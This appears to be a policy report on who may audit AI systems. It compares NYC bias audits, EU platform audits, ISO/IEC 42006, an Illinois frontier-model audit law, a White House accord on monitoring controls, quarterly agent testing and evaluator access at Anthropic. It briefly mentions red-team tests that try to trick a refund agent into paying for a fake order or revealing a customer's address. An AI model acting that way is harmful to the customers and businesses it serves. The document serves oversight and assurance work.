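The National Research Council set two preconditions for professionalising cybersecurity. The occupation must be well defined, and there must be a proven deficiency that the credential would fix. These preconditions apply just as well to AI, but they give quite different results for governance managers, management-system auditors and model evaluators.

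**Governance managers.** The job of AI governance manager does not yet have clear boundaries. Casovan used four years of IAPP surveys, along with public job profiles that the IAPP collected between January and July 2026, to sort the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Many of the profiles had overlapping responsibilities. Casovan thinks the basic tasks are becoming clearer, but writes that "the rules of play are still in flux" and that the market must mature before the IAPP can map the roles to a standard such as the European framework for IT skills.

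The evidence of a deficiency is also ambiguous. According to Maundrill, only 32% of professionals in earlier ISACA research believed their organisation adequately addressed AI risks. That could reflect a lack of knowledge, which an exam might help with, but it could equally reflect managers who ignore good advice or refuse to pay for controls. A voluntary exam like the AIGP seems reasonable at this stage, but requiring it would impose one list of topics on what may be eight kinds of work.

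**Management-system auditors** come closest to meeting the first condition. Although the AI part of their job is new, they have a published standard to audit against, a method that other auditors have used for decades, an established route from trainee to lead auditor, and principles of conduct such as independence and confidentiality.

They do less well on the second. UK assurance providers told the government that they struggled to find people with the full range of skills, which are likely to include machine learning, law and standards. A credential could help with that. But the failures at PIP and among Gujarat's pollution auditors had more to do with what auditors had to check and who paid them, which another exam would not have changed.

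**Model evaluators** need the least stable set of skills, because each new generation of models can make old tests too easy and require new ones. The UK government warned that best practice in AI assurance is still emerging and that certifying particular processes too early could imply a consensus that does not exist. An exam with a fixed list of approved methods would carry the same risk.

Assurance providers told the government that they also lacked access to information about the systems they were meant to assess. No exam can fix this, because even a skilled evaluator will not find evidence of broken software in test logs they cannot see.

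But an evaluator's competence is easier to test than a governance manager's. An examiner can plant a fault in a model or an evaluation and see who finds it, then use a different fault next year. The result would be out of date fairly soon, so the certificate should probably last for months rather than years, and should name the kind of model and fault the holder handled.

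## Who is allowed to audit AI systems

Nobody needs a licence to audit an AI system. A company that wants one checked can hire an accounting firm, a security consultancy, a university laboratory or an individual, whether or not they hold the credentials described in the previous section. But some laws and agreements now require outside audits of AI, and their wording affects who gets the work.

The table compares five sets of rules: New York City's law on hiring software, the EU's rules for the largest online platforms, the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, an Illinois law on frontier developers, and an accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

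| | New York City | EU platforms | ISO/IEC 42006 | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No qualification required | Proven expertise in risk management and technical matters | Knowledge of AI as well as auditing | "Demonstrated competence" and experience of working with frontier safety experts | Not defined |
| Independence | No role in building or using the tool, and no financial interest | No related consulting for a year before or after the audit | No consultancy on the client's management system | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Required but not defined |
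| Payment | No specific rule on fees | The platform pays, but not according to the result | The client pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | No rule |
| Access | No right of access | All relevant data and premises | Records, staff and sites | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Not defined |
| Publication | Summary of results | Full report, with redactions | Certificate only | Summary and redacted report | Reports go to a board committee |

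None of the three laws requires an auditor to hold a particular personal credential. Under all five sets of rules, the company that needs the audit can choose its auditor. Polluting plants in Gujarat could do the same before researchers assigned their auditors at random.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, but the law requires no training, exam or experience.

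The auditor's main job is to calculate "impact ratios". If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The employer must publish the ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

An audit can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them:

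| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
| All other employers | 2,000 of 4,000 | 2,000 of 4,000 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 2,100 of 4,200 | 2,060 of 4,200 | 0.98 |

Anyone applying to the first employer would see a reassuring 0.98.

Most applicants will not find a ratio. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool or has ignored the law.

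In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency also reviewed the bias audits themselves inadequately. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

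The law corrects one weakness of ISO certification by having auditors measure a tool's effect on applicants rather than check whether the employer has a procedure for fairness. It also makes some results public. But anyone can call themselves an auditor, and before the comptroller intervened, hardly anyone checked the audits.

### Large online platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers more than AI, but many of the systems auditors must examine are AI systems, such as those that recommend videos or remove posts.

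Auditors must have "proven expertise in the area of risk management, technical competence and capabilities". They must also show objectivity and professional ethics, for example by following a recognised code. No public body licenses them, so the platform is the first to judge whether an auditor meets these requirements.

The independence rules are more detailed than New York's. An audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row. Gujarat's limit was three years, and many of its auditors still filed false reports.

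Article 37 is strongest on access and publication. The platform has to give auditors all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. The auditors' report must describe what they examined and how, and explain anything they could not audit. Readers of DigiNotar's audit reports did not have this information. The auditors also give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to respond in writing, and it must later publish the audit report and its response, with confidential material removed.

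### Bodies that certify AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1, mainly by requiring audit teams to know about AI and setting out how to calculate the length of an AI audit.

This should prevent the most obvious failure, which is sending someone who has only audited factories to assess a machine-learning company. An accreditation body can also check whether a certification body follows the rules, which nobody does for New York's bias auditors.

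But the audit still concerns the management system, as DigiNotar's did. If a company sells software that detects tumours in X-rays, the auditor can check that the company tests each new version, but would not normally run the software to see how many tumours it misses. The company still pays the certification body, and the company's customers see only a certificate.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

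Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop frontier models. California and New York have similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports but do not require an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. They apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law would not cover a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power.

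The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. Read literally, this requirement means an audit firm must have worked with such experts before, but does not have to assign any to this audit. The report must list everyone who took part, so a reader could check whether any experts did.

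Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has a specific set of generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, argued that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. Much of that section concerns the developer's own safety framework. The developer decides how to define and assess dangerous capabilities, publishes its approach and must then follow it. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass an audit more easily than one with strict ones.

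But the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance has reason to ask whether that is true, which would take technical skill to answer. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor could conclude that the developer was wrong about its model but still complied.

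Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not expressly give them the right to run their own tests on a model. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions help prevent leaks that could let someone steal or misuse a model, but they also make it harder for auditors to check a long calculation or consult an outside expert.

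The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must describe and justify the redactions. Even state officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted copy. If the auditor's working papers reach the state, they are exempt from public records requests. That makes it hard to discover copied or careless audits by comparing one auditor's work for several clients, as reviewers of SOC 2 audits have started to do.

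The Illinois law, like the EU's, bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's outcome. It also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent the most direct kind of bribe, but an auditor can still profit from leniency by keeping the client. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year for its audit, and a critical report would raise the chance of the auditor losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The critical report would then reduce the auditor's expected fees for the following year by $300,000, even though this year's fee is fixed.

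The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. For a company just large enough to need an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, so someone like Elisabeth Schmitt, the PIP patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, would have to rely on other law.

### The White House accord

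On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a two-page accord on frontier models. It describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
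3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Large companies have their accounts checked in much the same way, through internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a public board to register and inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and the accord has no equivalent.

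The agreement is also voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so some committees may meet before they have any outside findings to discuss.

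The fourth layer could make a difference. An auditor who reports only to the manager responsible for safety depends on that manager to pass on bad news, but if the auditor reports to a committee of independent directors, the committee will hear it directly. The public still may not, and each company can decide what counts as independent and whom to hire. One company could keep its promise by hiring accountants to review its paperwork, and another by hiring researchers to attack its models.

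### Testing AI agents every quarter

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that works on standards and insurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

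The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. For the SOC 2 part, accountants might check that a manager approves changes to the refund limit and that the company logs each payment. In the technical tests, an evaluator could try to trick the agent into refunding an order that never existed or revealing another customer's address.

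Testers repeat the technical part each quarter. If a harmful fault appears at a random time and every test would catch it, yearly testing leaves it undiscovered for six months on average, compared with six weeks for quarterly testing. If each test has only a 50% chance of catching the fault, the averages rise to 18 months for yearly testing and four and a half months for quarterly testing. This assumes that each test is a fresh attempt, because testers who ran the same questions every quarter would miss the same fault every time.

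Quarterly testing therefore deals with part of the problem the card industry had with Target, where circumstances changed between assessments. The technical tests also go beyond management procedures. But the company being examined still picks its accountants, and SOC 2 already has a problem with rushed and copied reports, which adding a second certificate will not fix.

An insurer that pays for damage caused by an AI agent loses money if the tests are too lenient, whereas an ordinary auditor usually loses nothing. Insurers may therefore want stricter testing, but that only helps if they cover the kinds of damage customers worry about and have a say in the tests.

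### METR's access to Anthropic

Some outside assessments rely mainly on technical skill and access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the year to October 2026. Anthropic has started giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

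Suppose a developer reports that its new model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An evaluator with this kind of access could agree, but find that the developer's tests are weak and that the risk is low mainly because the model is not capable enough to do much damage.

The developer's conclusion is correct, but the main reason for reassurance would no longer hold for a more capable model. A certificate could not convey this. An auditor asked only whether the developer had followed its own procedures might report no faults.

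An evaluator's access to information could matter as much as their skill. If the developer's public report left out cases in which its monitoring had failed, an evaluator who had seen those cases would reach a less favourable view than an equally expert outsider who had read only the report. The public would still have to rely on the evaluator's account of those cases.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It asks evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

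This arrangement addresses British assurance providers' complaint that clients do not show them enough. It does less about who chooses the auditor, since Anthropic decides whom to invite. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight. METR's published results should help answer that, but the hardest test would be an evaluator saying that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

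### Accreditation or technical skill

Audit firms generally want formal rules on who may audit AI systems. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

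*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The argument resembles Akerlof's about used cars, since a thorough audit costs more than a superficial one but may look the same.

Accredited firms would gain if everyone needed accreditation. Their argument can still be right, and Desai concedes, against the firm's commercial interest, that neither experienced auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. But accreditation mostly confirms that a firm follows suitable procedures, and the firms that certified PIP and Ali Enterprises had some form of official approval.

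Technical evaluators put more emphasis on skill, access and freedom to publish. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The signatories want several evaluation organisations at each company, with relevant technical expertise and full editorial control over their findings. They also want evaluators to disclose their methods and the kind of access they had, and companies to let evaluators report disagreements.

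Using several evaluators is a safeguard that most older certification schemes lack. If each has an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, a single evaluator will miss it half the time, but three will all miss it only one time in eight. Evaluators who trained at the same companies and use the same methods will tend to miss the same flaws, so the real benefit would be smaller.

The letter's independence rules exclude evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or that accept payment that depends on their findings. Large accounting and consulting firms may find the ban on other significant business hardest to comply with, because they sell many services to the same clients.

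*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, has large gaps. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. It also cannot stop a developer from using future access as a reward, so an evaluator that takes no fee may still soften a report to be invited back.

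Evaluators could easily disclose job offers from developers and withdraw from the relevant projects. A long ban on former employees would be harder to adopt because it would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, having learned to do it at the companies that build them. Disclosure rules cannot remove evaluators' fear of losing access to models as long as each developer controls access to its own. A law could remove that fear by giving qualified evaluators a right of access or letting a public body assign them.

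Neither accreditation nor independence would guarantee a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise (*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). But it also points out that designing evaluations that measure what the assessors intend "remains notoriously difficult."

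### Britain's plan to certify people first

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance in its September 2025 roadmap. To see how they differ, take a company that tests hiring software for bias:

- **Professional certification or registration** would assess the person who runs the test.
- **Process certification** would assess the method used in the test.
- **Accreditation** would assess the company that sells it.

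The government chose to start with people. It thought the market was not yet mature enough for the other two, because assurance firms combine methods differently for different clients and accreditation bodies have few technical standards to apply. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated profession.

The first step is a consortium of professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation, which launched in June 2026. In its first year, it is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires, and a list of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with AI auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the field.

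The skills framework will have to cover different jobs. Government research with the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who assess the technology need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Assurance firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. A single credential for both groups could have the same problem as the CISSP, which covers many jobs with one exam.

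A good argument for this order is that certifying a method too early could lock in a bad one, whereas a competent person can change methods as the technology changes. But that argument assumes the main problem is a lack of competence, which was not the main problem at PIP or in Gujarat. The roadmap does not propose changing who selects or pays the auditor, and the code of ethics will be hard to enforce until auditors hold a credential that can be withdrawn.

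The work on what information auditors need may prove more valuable than the credential. Some audits might require only documents, while others might require the training data and the inner workings of the model. If the consortium publishes a list of what each kind of audit requires, a client that refuses to provide something on it will have to explain why, and a customer reading the report can see what was missing. The roadmap also mentions technical solutions, including a pilot, by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, of secure computing environments that let evaluators test a model without the developer handing it over.

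If the consortium keeps to its schedule, the code, the skills framework and the list should be ready by about June 2027. The roadmap sets no date for certifying anyone, so the first mandatory audits in Illinois could begin before Britain has a certified AI auditor.
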